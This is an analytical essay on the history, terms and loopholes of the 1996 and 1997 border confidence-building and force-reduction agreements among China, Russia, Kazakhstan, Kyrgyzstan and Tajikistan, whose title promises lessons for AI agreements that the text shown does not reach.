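# China's 1996 and 1997 Border Military Agreements with Russia and Central Asia, and What They Suggest for AI Agreements

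## How the two agreements came about

In April 1996 and April 1997, the presidents of China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan signed two military agreements about the land border, more than 7,000 kilometres long, that had once divided China from the Soviet Union. The first, the Agreement on Confidence Building in the Military Field in the Border Area (the 1996 agreement), committed them to limit exercises near the border, warn each other of large troop movements and exchange figures on their forces. The second, the Agreement on Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas (the 1997 agreement), caps the troops and weapons that each side may keep within about 100 kilometres of the border and lets each side send inspectors. Those inspections still take place in 2026. China has refused comparable openness about its nuclear forces, so the border agreements are unusual evidence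 of what it might accept in an agreement on artificial intelligence.

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as announcing an exercise or letting foreign officers watch it, that lowers the fear of attack without necessarily cutting any forces. Verification means checking whether a party keeps its commitments, through data, inspections or other means. Parity can mean that two sides have equal legal limits or equal actual strength, and sides with equal limits can have very unequal strength. The Joint Party is the treaty name for Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan acting together as one side, with China as the other. Outside the treaties, the five states were known as the Shanghai Five, and in 2001 they founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation with Uzbekistan.

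### From the clashes of 1969 to the talks of 1989

Chinese and Soviet troops fought along their border between March and September 1969. The worst fighting was at a small island in the Ussuri river, called Damansky in Russian and Zhenbao in Chinese, and there were further clashes in Xinjiang, in China's far west. The Soviet Union counted 58 of its soldiers dead and China counted 72 of its own, though Soviet estimates of Chinese losses run to 800. The two largest communist states came close to a general war, and in the following years the Soviet Union kept very large forces along the border and in Mongolia.

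The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs dates the first talks on repairing relations with the Soviet Union to the autumn of 1979. The talks made no progress, lapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and resumed in October 1982, when Chinese envoys named three obstacles: the Soviet troops on the Chinese and Mongolian borders, Soviet support for Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, and the occupation of Afghanistan. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, signalled that he would remove these obstacles. Wacker (2001), in *Die »Shanghaier Organisation für Zusammenarbeit«*, a study for a German foreign-policy institute, credits that signal with making the reconciliation possible.

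When Gorbachev visited Beijing in May 1989, during the Tiananmen protests, he and the Chinese leaders agreed to cut the forces along the border to the minimum that normal neighbourly relations required, according to the website Our China Story (2025). Both armies were already shrinking without a treaty. NBR's *Sino-Soviet Relations and U.S. Policy*, an American analysis written when formal talks had barely begun, lists Soviet divisions leaving Mongolia, a larger Soviet drawdown in Siberia and general cuts in the Chinese army. It treats most of these moves as unilateral, with each government apparently assuming that the other would eventually reciprocate. Since reductions had already begun, the negotiators who first met in November 1989 had to agree on what would count as a reduction and where.

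### The positions of February 1990

The second round ran from 8 to 23 February 1990. *Round Two Negotiations on Working Out an Agreement About the Guiding Principles* (1990), a Soviet working chart from that month in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, lists three unresolved issues, with each side's position and a possible compromise. Soviet officials prepared it for a working group of their own ministries, so it reports the Chinese positions secondhand, and the compromises are Soviet proposals.

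| Issue | Soviet position | Chinese position | Compromise in the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the zone | Depends on how much territory the main opposing groupings cover | Comparatively narrow and equal on each side, within about 200 km | "Comparable" zones, dimensions to follow later, plus a separate agreement for regions with special conditions |
| Withdrawal of equipment | Include a clause on it | Remove the clause | Destruction, dismantling, civilian conversion or "other means" |
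| Military facilities | Leave them out of the reductions | Include them | Make the facilities of reduced formations unusable, or convert them to civilian use, by agreed dates |

The quarrel over depth was really about whose troops the agreement would catch. Soviet officials spelled out the difficulty in a note to their fallback drafts of the article on zones, also in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. On the western part of the border the two armies stood at comparable distances, and equal depth suited both. In the east, Soviet troops stood near the border and Chinese troops far behind it. (Geography had a good deal to do with this. The Trans-Siberian Railway and the main cities of the Russian Far East lie close to China.)

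To use invented numbers, suppose each side has ten divisions in the east. All ten Soviet divisions are within 150 kilometres of the border, while eight of the Chinese ones are 300 kilometres back. A zone 200 kilometres deep on each side would then contain ten Soviet divisions and two Chinese, so an equal ceiling of five would require the Soviet army to remove five divisions and the Chinese army none. Under the Soviet rule, the zone would reach back to wherever the main Chinese force was, and China would have to reduce that force too, or at least discuss reducing it.

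The chart gives no reasons for the other two disagreements, but both were probably about how easily Soviet forces could return. If withdrawal counted as reduction, the Soviet army could meet its obligations by moving tanks out of the zone instead of scrapping them, and could later bring them back by rail. Troops could also reoccupy any barracks, depots and airfields left intact. China's positions on equipment and facilities would have made a return slower and more expensive than the Soviet positions would, and would also have left Moscow with the cost of demolition.

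China wanted the word "withdrawal" removed, and the proposed compromise replaced it with "other means". In a note under the text, the Soviet drafters explained that other means include withdrawal. The chart does not make clear whether China was meant to see the note.

The last of the Soviet negotiators' fallback drafts, labelled the "extreme position", accepted zones of equal depth. However, the accompanying note limited equal depth to the western sector, and the draft left regions with special conditions to a further agreement. The Soviet side's successors eventually conceded more than this. The zone in the final agreements has equal depth along the whole border, and at 100 kilometres it is half the figure China named in 1990. Moscow did gain something in the 1997 agreement, which has separate rules for the Khabarovsk and Vladivostok areas. These rules appear to derive from the draft's provision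 for regions with special conditions. The agreement also seems to list moving formations out of the zone among the permitted ways to cut personnel, but this is uncertain because the full English version on a Kazakh legal site, zakonpravo.kz's *The ratification of the agreement between the Republic of Kazakhstan*, is a poor machine translation.

### The guiding principles and what followed

The Soviet and Chinese foreign ministers signed an agreement on guiding principles for reducing forces and building confidence along the border in Moscow on 24 April 1990, during a visit by the Chinese premier, Li Peng. *The Soviet Union and China Signed an Agreement* (1990), a Washington Post report carried in the Roanoke Times, described the signing as a goodwill gesture that drew attention away from a widening ideological rift. That description is partly right, since the principles left the hard questions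 of numbers and zones for later. But the preambles of the 1996 and 1997 agreements both cite the principles, and Wacker regards the 1996 agreement as essentially an elaboration of them.

The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Internal Soviet Guide for Planned Sino-Soviet Border Security Negotiations in 1990* (1990) sets out Soviet plans for the next stage. It called for four or five rounds a year, each lasting four to six weeks, with one working group on reductions and another on confidence-building and monitoring. It put the most emphasis on the order of business. The two sides would first agree on which kinds of forces to reduce, then exchange basic data across whole military districts, and only then draw the zones. On the Chinese side, the exchange would have covered the Lanzhou, Shenyang and Beijing districts, including formations deep in the interior. On the Soviet side, it would have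 left out the Maritime Territory around Vladivostok. The guide predicted that China would respond by proposing a data exchange limited to narrow zones of 100 to 200 kilometres, which Chinese negotiators had "repeatedly mentioned", and it advised the Soviet delegation to defend its own sequence.

China got its way on this point too, so the five states exchange data only on the 100-kilometre zone. They kept the format of the Soviet plan, and the 1997 agreement is a main treaty with several protocols attached.

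By the third round, in April 1991, the Chinese delegation wanted to begin drafting. In a Soviet memorandum, *Third Round of Soviet-Chinese Negotiations*, Kireyev and Krivitsky (1991) reported that China proposed one general agreement covering all the issues. It would be based on the 1990 principles and add a political commitment that neither side would use its forces in the border region to attack the other. Each delegation would write a draft, and they would start merging the two in Beijing that June. The Chinese negotiators warned that this would take a long time. Kireyev and Krivitsky recommended accepting the proposal. The promise not to attack eventually became Article 1 of the 1996 agreement, but that agreement covered only confidence-building, and the states settled reductions in a separate agreement a year later.

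### Four successor states on one side

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and its border with China passed to Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. The talks resumed with all four in 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas*. Wacker reports that Chinese leaders privately considered the Soviet collapse a betrayal of socialism, blamed Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin for it, and disagreed about whether to continue the rapprochement with Russia. In her account, it continued because the Chinese and Russian governments both wanted to build on the results they already had.

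The four successor states sent a joint delegation, which was the origin of the Joint Party, and the format became known as "4+1". The five states' envoys to the United Nations circulated the full text of the 1996 agreement there (Qin, Arystanbekova and colleagues, 1996). Its preamble defines the four as one party and China as the other. Any of the four may leave on six months' notice, and the agreement stays in force as long as China and at least one of them remain. Wacker concludes that the agreements are strictly speaking bilateral despite having five signatories, because they regulate the border between China and the former Soviet Union, not the borders among the post-Soviet states.

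The arrangement appealed to the Central Asian governments, which had been independent for only a few months, because they did not have to face China alone. Wacker adds that they probably lacked enough specialists for the mapping and similar work. The drawback was that Russia seems to have taken the lead. RFE/RL (1997), the American-funded broadcaster, reported that Yeltsin had written to the three Central Asian leaders in February 1997, weeks after the negotiators had finished their work, about Moscow's plan to sign a force-reduction agreement with China, and had proposed that all five states sign it, as they had the 1996 agreement in Shanghai.

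China and its neighbours negotiated the border itself alongside the military talks, with some of the same people involved in both. China and the Soviet Union had signed an agreement on the eastern section, about 4,300 kilometres long, in May 1991, but it left out three river islands. Tagirova, in *Defining the Borderlands*, writes that Soviet fears about secession at home led Moscow to slow the talks and set the most contentious stretches aside. Surveyors marked the line between 1994 and 1997, despite loud protests in the Russian Far East. Russia and China signed an agreement on their short western section on 3 September 1994, and it took effect on 17 October 1995, according to the official text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *中华人民共和国和俄罗斯联邦关于中俄国界西段的协定* (1994). Kazakhstan signed with China in April 1994 and Kyrgyzstan in July 1996, and both needed supplementary agreements later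 in the decade. Tajikistan, in civil war until 1997, reached only a partial settlement in 1999, because China claimed a large part of the Pamir mountains. In each case the governments signed what they could agree on and kept talking about the rest. They took the same approach to the military talks. The Tajik border was still unsettled when they signed the 1997 agreement, and a protocol to that agreement provides for redrawing the zone once the border questions are resolved.

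### Two signings

The negotiators had hoped to finish texts on both confidence-building and reductions by 1994. They met in private several times a year, and the first public reports of real progress that Wacker found date from 1995. Meanwhile, China and Russia reached other military understandings between themselves. In July 1994 they agreed on preventing dangerous incidents, and that September they promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other or keep them aimed at each other.

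Confidence-building was the easier half of the talks to settle, and the presidents signed the 1996 agreement in Shanghai on 26 April. Uighur groups in Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan had urged their governments not to sign. Wacker recounts that they feared the agreement would end any hope of official support for independence in Xinjiang. Yeltsin called the signing an "epic event". Under the agreement, neither side may place *new* military units, other than border troops, within 10 kilometres of the line. The RFE/RL report from the ceremony overstated this, describing a demilitarised border with only border guards along a strip on each side.

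Talks on reductions were still stalled that spring. The Jamestown Foundation noted at the time that Jiang Zemin, the Chinese president, would say only that he hoped for an agreement soon. Pavel Grachev, the Russian defence minister, thought an early agreement on the eastern section unlikely. China had apparently proposed that troops move more than 100 kilometres back from the border, and Russia had nowhere to house them, a version of the problem from 1990. By the end of the year the two sides had found a solution. FAS notes that the final agreement limits troop numbers but lets the troops stay where they are, so it creates no empty belt 100 kilometres wide. The Independent's *Russia and China agree to reduce border forces* reported the breakthrough from Beijing, after 22 meetings over seven years.

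The five presidents signed the agreement in Moscow on 24 April 1997, seven years to the day after the guiding principles. RFE/RL (1997) reported that Jiang called it the first treaty on reducing military forces in the Asia-Pacific region. Russian officials presented it as a better way to security than enlarging military blocs, which the Jamestown Foundation's *Presidents Sign Border Agreement* (1997) interpreted as a criticism of NATO. According to Wacker, some Russian newspapers complained that Russia would bear most of the consequences because the Chinese troops were already outside the zone. Soviet officials had worried about the same thing in 1990. Other reports said that Russian forces were already below the new ceilings by the time of the signing. If so, Russia gave up less than the critics supposed.

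Neither agreement took effect when it was signed. The 1996 agreement was to enter into force once China and all four states of the Joint Party had given written notice that they had completed their domestic procedures, on the date of the last notice. The 1997 agreement appears to follow the same rule. The date the 1996 agreement entered into force is uncertain; FAS and the Chinese Foreign Ministry record only the signing. The 1997 agreement was in force by October 1999. On 20 October, the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that Russia and China had held a first trial inspection in the Primorye region on 11–16 October in connection with the agreement's entry into force, according to a briefing excerpted in FAS's *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas News*. The parties had 24 months from entry into force to complete their reductions.

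## Limits on exercises and duties to notify

The working rules of the 1996 agreement are in Articles 4 to 9 of the text that Qin and colleagues circulated. They limit exercises, list the movements that each side must announce, and set out how one side can ask the other about something that worries it. Most apply in the border zone, which extends 100 kilometres on each side. The limits on exercises differ sharply between the eastern and western sections. The eastern section is the long Russian–Chinese border that mostly follows the Amur and Ussuri rivers. The western section combines the short Russian–Chinese border west of Mongolia with China's borders with Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan.

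### Caps on exercises

In the eastern section, neither side may hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops in the border zone, and each may hold only one a year with more than 25,000. In the western section, the cap is 4,000 troops or 50 battle tanks. The agreement does not explain the tenfold difference. One likely reason is that much of the Russian army in the Far East had its barracks inside the zone, so a low cap would have stopped it from training where it was based.

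Tighter rules apply close to the border. Within 15 kilometres, live-fire exercises may involve no more than one regiment each (usually one to three thousand soldiers). The ban on new units within 10 kilometres does not affect units already there.

Article 4 also forbids exercises directed against the other side, but the agreement gives no test for deciding whether an exercise is. Stein argues in *Defending the East* that two large Russian exercises in the Far East, Vostok 2010 and Vostok 2014, could only have had China as their intended audience. They rehearsed land warfare near the Chinese border, and the United States had no comparable forces in the region. The Russian defence ministry named no opponent. If Stein is right, Russia broke the ban, but China would have had to prove Russia's intention, which is much harder than counting troops. By contrast, China took part in Vostok 2018, sending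 3,200 troops to join nearly 300,000 Russians, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018). Those troops would have seen far more than a few invited observers could.

### Notices and observers

The agreement has separate thresholds for announcing an activity and for inviting the other side to watch it. Some thresholds are binding and others are voluntary.

| Activity | Size | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise in the border zone | More than 25,000 troops | Mandatory notice |
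| Troops temporarily brought into the zone from outside | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, or more | Mandatory notice |
| Reservists called up to the zone | 9,000 or more | Mandatory notice |
| Exercise inside or outside the zone | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, or more | Voluntary notice |
| Exercise in the zone | 35,000 troops or more | Mandatory invitation to observers |
| Exercise in the zone | 25,000 troops or more | Invitation on a reciprocal basis |
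| Exercise inside or outside the zone | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, or more | Voluntary, reciprocal invitation |

A notice goes through diplomatic channels at least ten days before the activity begins. It covers the number of troops and of units of regimental size or larger, and the tanks, armoured vehicles, heavy artillery, aircraft, helicopters and tactical missile launchers involved. It also gives the purpose, timetable, area and level of command. The agreement's annex, which the Republic of Kazakhstan (1996) published with its ratification law, defines a battle tank broadly enough to include many light tanks, since a 75-millimetre gun is sufficient. The definition is for the annual data exchange, but the parties presumably use it for exercises too.

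The host must invite observers earlier, at least 30 days before the exercise. The invited side may send up to six people and pays for their journey, while the host pays for their stay and decides where they may go. The agreement does not define "reciprocal" for exercises of 25,000 to 35,000 troops. The most natural reading is that each side invites observers as long as the other does the same.

Suppose that the Russian army plans three exercises in the eastern section, using only troops already stationed in the zone and no reservists.

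- **20,000 troops.** Russia need not tell China anything. It may send a notice and invite observers if it wishes, and it may repeat the exercise as often as it likes. Vostok 2010 had about this many troops by Stein's count, though he does not say how many of them were in the border zone.
- **27,000 troops.** Russia must give ten days' notice, and it has now used up its one exercise above 25,000 for the year. It should invite Chinese observers if China does the same for Russia.
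- **36,000 troops.** Russia must invite observers whatever China does. Because the invitation has to arrive 30 days ahead, China learns of this exercise almost three weeks earlier than the notice alone would require. Russia also cannot hold it in the same year as the exercise with 27,000.

If 9,000 of the 20,000 soldiers in the first case come from bases outside the zone, Russia must announce their arrival, even though the exercise is below its own threshold. The rule on incoming troops is more useful than the rule on exercises because its threshold is about a third as high and it covers reinforcement, which is what a neighbour would worry about most.

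In the western section, the agreement restricts the armies considerably but requires them to disclose little, because the exercise thresholds have almost no effect. It forbids any exercise there with more than 4,000 troops, so an exercise large enough to require a notice would be more than six times the legal limit. The mandatory and reciprocal observer thresholds are also far above the limit, and even the voluntary ones can only matter for exercises held outside the zone. China could therefore run one exercise after another with 3,900 troops and 45 tanks near the Kyrgyz border, and Kyrgyzstan would have no right to hear of them or watch them. For a country with a very small army, these would not be small exercises. The parties must still announce 9,000 incoming troops, 250 incoming tanks or 9,000 reservists in the west.

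### The European numbers

Most of these figures come from Europe. The Vienna Document 1994, reprinted in full in IFSH's *OSCE-Yearbook 1995/1996* (1997), contained the confidence-building rules of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. Russia and the Central Asian states belonged to the conference (Bailes, Hagelin and colleagues, *Armament and Disarmament in the Caucasus and Central Asia*, 2003). China was the only one of the five countries that had never worked under such rules.

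| Rule | Vienna Document 1994 | 1996 agreement, eastern section |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory notice of an exercise | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | More than 25,000 troops |
| Length of notice | 42 days | 10 days |
| Mandatory observers | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 35,000 troops |
| Exercises above 25,000 troops | Up to three a year | One a year |
| Exercises above 40,000 troops | One every two years | None |

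The border negotiators kept the European figures of 9,000 and 13,000 troops for exercises but made them voluntary. They set the threshold for mandatory notice at 25,000, a figure already used in the *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament*, part of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. European governments had described the 1975 measure as voluntary, so the 1996 agreement was stricter in making notice at that threshold a treaty obligation. Still, the five states were roughly as open about exercises as Europe had been two decades earlier.

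The 1996 agreement's limits on exercises look tougher than the European ones, but they apply only within a border strip 100 kilometres deep, whereas the European limits applied across whole countries or large parts of them. An army can still train with 60,000 troops just behind the strip.

### River warships and accidents

The agreement is much stricter about river warships. Naval combat vessels may enter the border zone temporarily, to help after a natural disaster or to pass through. Russian vessels may also visit Khabarovsk and Blagoveshchensk to use the repair yards or take part in public holidays. Any other visit requires the other side's consent, and neither side may have more than four such vessels in the zone at once.

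The UN's English text leaves it unclear whether the seven-day deadline for reporting a vessel's entry falls before or after the entry. Kazakhstan's version requires notice seven days in advance, with the purpose of the visit, the dates, and the vessel's type, number and coordinates. So Russia has to report a single gunboat in detail but can exercise 20,000 local troops without reporting anything. This is probably because rivers form much of the border, and a gunboat on the Amur is already within range of the other bank.

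Article 8 deals with accidents. Each side must try to keep its shells and missiles from straying across the border, and must not let its lasers or radio jamming harm the other side's people or equipment. If something goes wrong, the side responsible must stop, clarify what happened and pay for the damage. Russia and China had already addressed some of these risks in their 1994 agreement on dangerous incidents, whose subjects included accidental border crossings, the jamming of radar and radio, and unauthorised missile launches, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China Sign Accident Agreement*.

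### Asking for an explanation

Either side can request information through diplomatic channels if a situation near the border is unclear or if it doubts that the other is keeping the agreement. The other side must reply within seven days, or within two in an emergency. If the reply does not settle the matter, the side that asked may request a further explanation or propose a meeting. The agreement sets no deadline for the meeting, and the two sides must agree on where to hold it.

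Beyond this, the side under suspicion may invite the other side to visit the area in question, but it does not have to. If it does, it decides how many people may come and under what conditions. A government with something to hide can therefore answer on the seventh day, answer a second time, and never allow a visit.

The European rules also left such visits to the host's discretion, but they required a reply within 48 hours and gave every state a separate right to inspect. Each state had to accept up to three inspections a year on its territory, with no more than one from any single country. The 1996 agreement had no equivalent, and the five states added inspections only in the 1997 agreement.

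A deadline for replies does not guarantee a useful reply. On 10 February 2022, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania used a later version of the European rules to ask Belarus about the troops and weapons in a joint exercise with Russia. According to the encyclopedia entry *Vienna Document*, the Russian ambassador to Belarus said on television that the forces were below the notification limit and there was nothing to worry about. Russia invaded Ukraine two weeks later, partly from Belarusian territory.

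### What an attacker would have to reveal

A government planning an attack in the eastern section could delay breaking the letter of the 1996 agreement in several ways. It could assemble its forces 110 kilometres from the border, where notices are only voluntary, and move them forward at the last moment. It could bring troops into the zone in groups of 8,000, because the agreement does not make clear whether separate movements count together. It could also hold two exercises of 24,000 troops side by side, putting 48,000 soldiers in the field with no mandatory notice, because the agreement does not define what makes two exercises one. The European rules at least referred to a single operational command and limited how many large exercises a state could hold at the same time. Aircraft and missiles do not trigger a notice, though notices triggered by troop numbers include them.

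The duty to announce incoming troops covers only temporary transfers, which leaves another gap. A division that moved into the zone permanently in January might not be reported until the annual data exchange in December.

These gaps matter less for a large invasion than for a limited attack. A government could not easily assemble several hundred thousand troops in secret, and near the border it would soon cross a threshold. It would then have to send a notice, which would alert the other side, or break the agreement. A neighbour that saw 30,000 troops arrive without a notice could rule out routine training, because routine training would have come with one. But the 1996 agreement provided no means of detecting the troops. Russia and China could use their own satellites and intelligence services, while Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan presumably depended on what Russia chose to share.

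The rules would give little or no warning of a smaller attack, such as the seizure of a river island or a border town, because the few thousand soldiers needed would already be in the zone. The limit on live fire near the border and the ban on new units there make such an attack somewhat harder to prepare, but they would not reveal the preparations.

Russia tested the ten-day rule, perhaps unintentionally, in July 2013. *Military Holds Largest Maneuvers Since Soviet Era* (Krainova, 2013) reported that a surprise drill in the Far East began late on a Friday, hours after Vladimir Putin ordered it. It involved up to 160,000 personnel, almost a quarter of Russia's armed forces, and about 1,000 tanks and armoured vehicles (Golts, *Some Military Dreams Never Come True*, 2013). The next day the deputy defence minister, Anatoly Antonov, said he would brief the military attachés of neighbouring countries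 on Monday (Interfax, *Senior Russian military official to inform military attaches about surprise troops inspection*, 2013). Space War reported that he said Russia had broken no international obligations and claimed that the attachés had heard of the drill immediately after the order. By either account, they had at most a few hours' notice.

The European rules of 1994 made an exception for surprise drills, which a government could announce as the troops set out. The 1996 agreement has no such exception. It allows "timely" notice when an emergency forces troops to move, but a planned test of readiness is hardly an emergency. Whether Russia owed China ten days' notice therefore depends on how many troops were in the border zone or entered it. *The Russian army* (Wilk, 2013) places the most spectacular manoeuvres on Sakhalin, which is far from China, and in the Trans-Baikal region, which borders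 it, but gives no breakdown by distance from the border. After meeting the attachés, Antonov said he could hardly recall a negative remark from abroad, though he had good reason to say so (Interfax, *Foreign military experts monitoring Russian war games*, 2013). Moscow may also have told Beijing before it told its own soldiers. Such a notice would have gone through diplomatic channels, and the agreement requires both sides to keep the information they exchange secret.

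## The 100-kilometre zone and the force ceilings

The 1996 agreement let each army keep any number of troops near the border, provided that it announced the largest movements. The 1997 agreement added ceilings, which limit how many troops or weapons of a given type each side may keep in the border zone. China's ceilings are the same as those for the four states of the Joint Party combined. Parts of the translation on zakonpravo.kz are unintelligible, but the figures are legible and sum correctly. The total for troops also matches the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary, which Our China Story reproduces.

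### How the parties drew the zone

The negotiators seem to have measured the 100 kilometres from a smoothed version of the border, at right angles on both sides, because the true border follows rivers and mountain ridges and measuring from every bend would have been impractical. They marked the zone's outer limits in red on Soviet and Chinese maps at a scale of 1:1,000,000. A red line half a millimetre wide on such a map covers half a kilometre of ground, so each side also described its boundary in words, from one town, river or road to the next. The maps and the descriptions are both part of the agreement.

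The protocol on the zone appears to bar either side from citing the zone's boundary in support of a territorial claim. The border talks were still going on, and a line drawn 100 kilometres from the border implies where the border is. In one southern region, presumably the disputed part of the Pamirs, the parties seem to have drawn no zone boundary.

On Russian territory, the zone takes in Khabarovsk, Vladivostok, Birobidzhan and Belogorsk, along with most of the last 2,000 kilometres of the Trans-Siberian Railway. On the Chinese side of the eastern section, the boundary runs about 10 kilometres north-east of Jiamusi and 18 kilometres east of Mudanjiang, which leaves both cities just outside. (The west is less lopsided. Yining, a Chinese city near Kazakhstan, is inside the zone, while Osh, in southern Kyrgyzstan, is just outside.)

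### What each side may keep

| Ceiling for each side | Total | Eastern section | Western section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops, excluding border troops | 130,400 | 119,400 | 11,000 |
| of which ground forces | 115,400 | 104,400 | 11,000 |
| of which air force | 14,100 | 14,100 | 0 |
| of which air-defence aviation | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Battle tanks | 3,900 | 3,810 | 90 |
| Armoured vehicles | 5,890 | 5,670 | 220 |
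| Artillery systems | 4,540 | 4,510 | 30 |
| Tactical missile launchers | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| Combat aircraft | 290 | 290 | 0 |
| Combat helicopters | 434 | 434 | 0 |
| Border troops | 55,000 | 38,500 | 16,500 |
| Border troops' armoured vehicles | 820 | 680 | 140 |
| Border troops' combat helicopters | 80 | 70 | 10 |

The eastern ceilings are high. The border agreement allows 3,810 tanks in a single strip of the Far East and Siberia, while the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited Russia to about 6,400 in all of its territory west of the Urals.

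In the west, the ceilings allow almost no heavy forces. Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan may keep a combined 90 tanks along roughly 3,000 kilometres of border, and China may keep 90 on its side. The agreement does not seem to divide the Joint Party's share among its four members. Border troops may outnumber the army there by three to two. The ceilings also close a gap in the 1996 rules, which required a side to announce tanks entering the western zone only when there were 250 or more. A 91st tank on either side violates the 1997 agreement unless it is passing through or falls under another exception.

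FAS gives the Russian limit on armoured vehicles as 4,500, but the agreement sets it at 5,890. FAS probably counted only vehicles in active units, for which the ceiling is 4,520, though it may also have confused the vehicles with the artillery. It describes the 3,810 tanks as Russia's quota, which is nearly right. This is the ceiling for the eastern section, where Russia is the only member of the Joint Party, but Russia also shares the other 90 tanks with the Central Asian states along the short western stretch of the Russian–Chinese border.

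The agreement sets separate limits for weapons in active units and weapons in storage. In the east, each side may have 2,960 tanks in active units and 850 in storage. Both limits seem to be binding, so a side with 3,000 active tanks and none in storage would be in violation even though its total was far below the combined 3,810. The distinction makes sense because an army needs time to bring stored tanks back into service and find crews for them. The storage category includes more than a third of the permitted artillery but no aircraft or helicopters.

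What the ceilings cover depends a good deal on the definitions. Artillery means guns, howitzers, mortars and rocket launchers with a calibre of 122 millimetres or more, which excludes the 120-millimetre mortars common in both armies. The European treaty's threshold was 100 millimetres. Basic trainers do not count as combat aircraft. Reconnaissance and electronic-warfare aircraft have no ceiling, but each side must tell the other how many it has and where they are.

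### What the ceilings leave out

The Jamestown Foundation noted that few details were public when the presidents signed the agreement. Much of what the press knew about its scope came from unnamed Russian government experts who spoke to the Interfax news agency. The Indian newspaper Business Standard (1997) reported them as saying that the agreement would limit land forces, short-range aviation and anti-aircraft defence, but not the strategic missile forces, long-range aviation or the navy.

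These exclusions suited Russia, whose Pacific Fleet has its headquarters in Vladivostok, inside the zone. The agreement's definition of personnel covers the ground forces, the air force, air-defence aviation and border troops, so sailors and marines do not appear to count. The 1996 agreement already restricts river warships. Russia also kept its nuclear forces, its main protection against a much more populous neighbour, out of the talks.

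The ceiling on tactical missiles covers only launchers for missiles with a range of up to 500 kilometres, which favoured China. Russia had no land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, because the Soviet Union had given them up in a 1987 treaty with the United States. China was not a party to that treaty and was building such missiles. It could have put them anywhere in the zone without using up any of the 96 launchers it was allowed.

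The press reports' term "anti-aircraft defence" was probably too broad. The agreement counts air-defence *aviation*, and a ceiling of 900 people would suit a fighter regiment better than the missile batteries and radar stations of a whole region. The ceilings also do not cover ammunition. Three days after the signing, artillery depots near Bira, a town close to the edge of the zone, caught fire. They held 42,000 tonnes of ammunition, according to Russian press reports summarised in *NAPSNet Daily Report 05 May, 1997* (1997), a digest from the Nautilus Institute, an American research group. That much ammunition is enough to matter in a war, but the agreement's totals would not have included it.

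The agreement does not count weapons still in production or testing or, apparently, retired weapons awaiting disposal. This would exempt new helicopters at the factory in Arsenyev, a Russian town on the boundary of the zone. Weapons in transit are also exempt if they spend no more than 15 days in the zone. Russia could hardly have done without this exemption, since a train carrying tanks to Vladivostok has to cross the zone. However, the agreement does not seem to limit how many weapons may be in transit at once. If Russia sent 500 tanks along the railway, they could legally be in the zone for two weeks on top of the 3,810 already there, although the 1996 agreement would probably require Russia to give notice.

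A government could also try to escape the ceilings by relabelling its troops. The Soviet army did this in Europe around the time of the 1990 treaty, when it transferred three motorised rifle divisions to the navy and argued that the treaty no longer covered them. The resulting dispute lasted until the following summer. The text of the border agreement is garbled, but it appears to bar both sides from transferring people or weapons due for reduction to branches of the armed forces that have no ceiling, or to the border troops in the zone.

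### Khabarovsk and Vladivostok

The special districts around Khabarovsk and Vladivostok, which are exempt from inspection, are small. The boundary of the first follows the outskirts of Khabarovsk and some neighbouring villages. The second covers the peninsula on which Vladivostok stands, a few islands to the south and the land as far as the town of Artyom. China has no special districts.

Khabarovsk was the headquarters of Russia's Far Eastern Military District. If troops in these districts did not count towards the ceilings, Russia could have met its obligations by moving surplus regiments into the two cities.

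The districts' troops and weapons most likely count toward the ceilings, since the article on the zone and the matching article in the protocol both seem to include them. In the protocol article, the translation on zakonpravo.kz uses part of the odd phrase that it uses for "ceiling" in the articles that set the numbers. But the rest of the sentence makes no sense, so only the Russian or Chinese text could settle the point.

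Suppose the two districts count toward the ceiling, and Chinese inspectors have confirmed 3,000 Russian tanks in the rest of the eastern section. Russia may then have at most 810 tanks in the two districts. China cannot send anyone to count them, but it can compare satellite photographs with that limit. Without the limit, even a very good photograph of a tank park in Khabarovsk would not be evidence of a violation.

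### Getting down to the ceilings, and going above them

The two sides had 24 months to reduce their troops and weapons to the ceilings. But the limits on border troops applied from the first day, which suggests that both sides were already within them.

A side can reduce its troops in three ways. It can disband units, from whole divisions down to separate battalions and air squadrons. It can cut a unit's authorised size but leave it in place. It can also move units out of the zone, which China had resisted in 1990. For weapons, the agreement's list includes destroying them, dismantling them, converting them to civilian use and putting them on display. Governments could apparently also use them as targets.

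Another clause seems to require that anything withdrawn from the zone be moved a considerable distance away. That would partly address China's worry about a quick return, but there is no sign of a minimum distance. A tank regiment that moved from 90 to 200 kilometres from the border would no longer count towards the ceilings, yet would be perhaps a day away by rail.

A side may also exceed the troop ceiling while it replaces personnel. The text is rough here, but the most plausible reading is that a side may exceed the ceiling once a year by up to 35 percent, or twice a year by up to 30 percent, for no more than 90 days each time. It must notify the other side. The two options probably reflect the two armies' conscription schedules. Russia called up conscripts in spring and autumn, and China once a year. New recruits and the soldiers they replace overlap for some weeks after each call-up.

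The allowance is generous for a change of conscripts. In the east, 35 percent comes to almost 42,000 extra troops, for a total of about 161,000. Under the other option, a side could have up to 155,000 troops there for 180 days a year, nearly half the time. The legible part of the text does not require the extra troops to be recruits. But the allowance seems to apply only to people, so the extra soldiers could not bring more tanks or guns.

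### Did the ceilings force real cuts?

Russia planned to reduce its forces in the zone by 15 percent, according to FAS. If this refers to troops in the eastern section and the cut was meant to end exactly at the ceiling of 119,400, Russia would have started with about 140,000 troops and cut about 21,000. That would be a real but modest reduction after seven years of talks. But according to other reports at the time, Russian forces were already below the ceilings when the agreement was signed.

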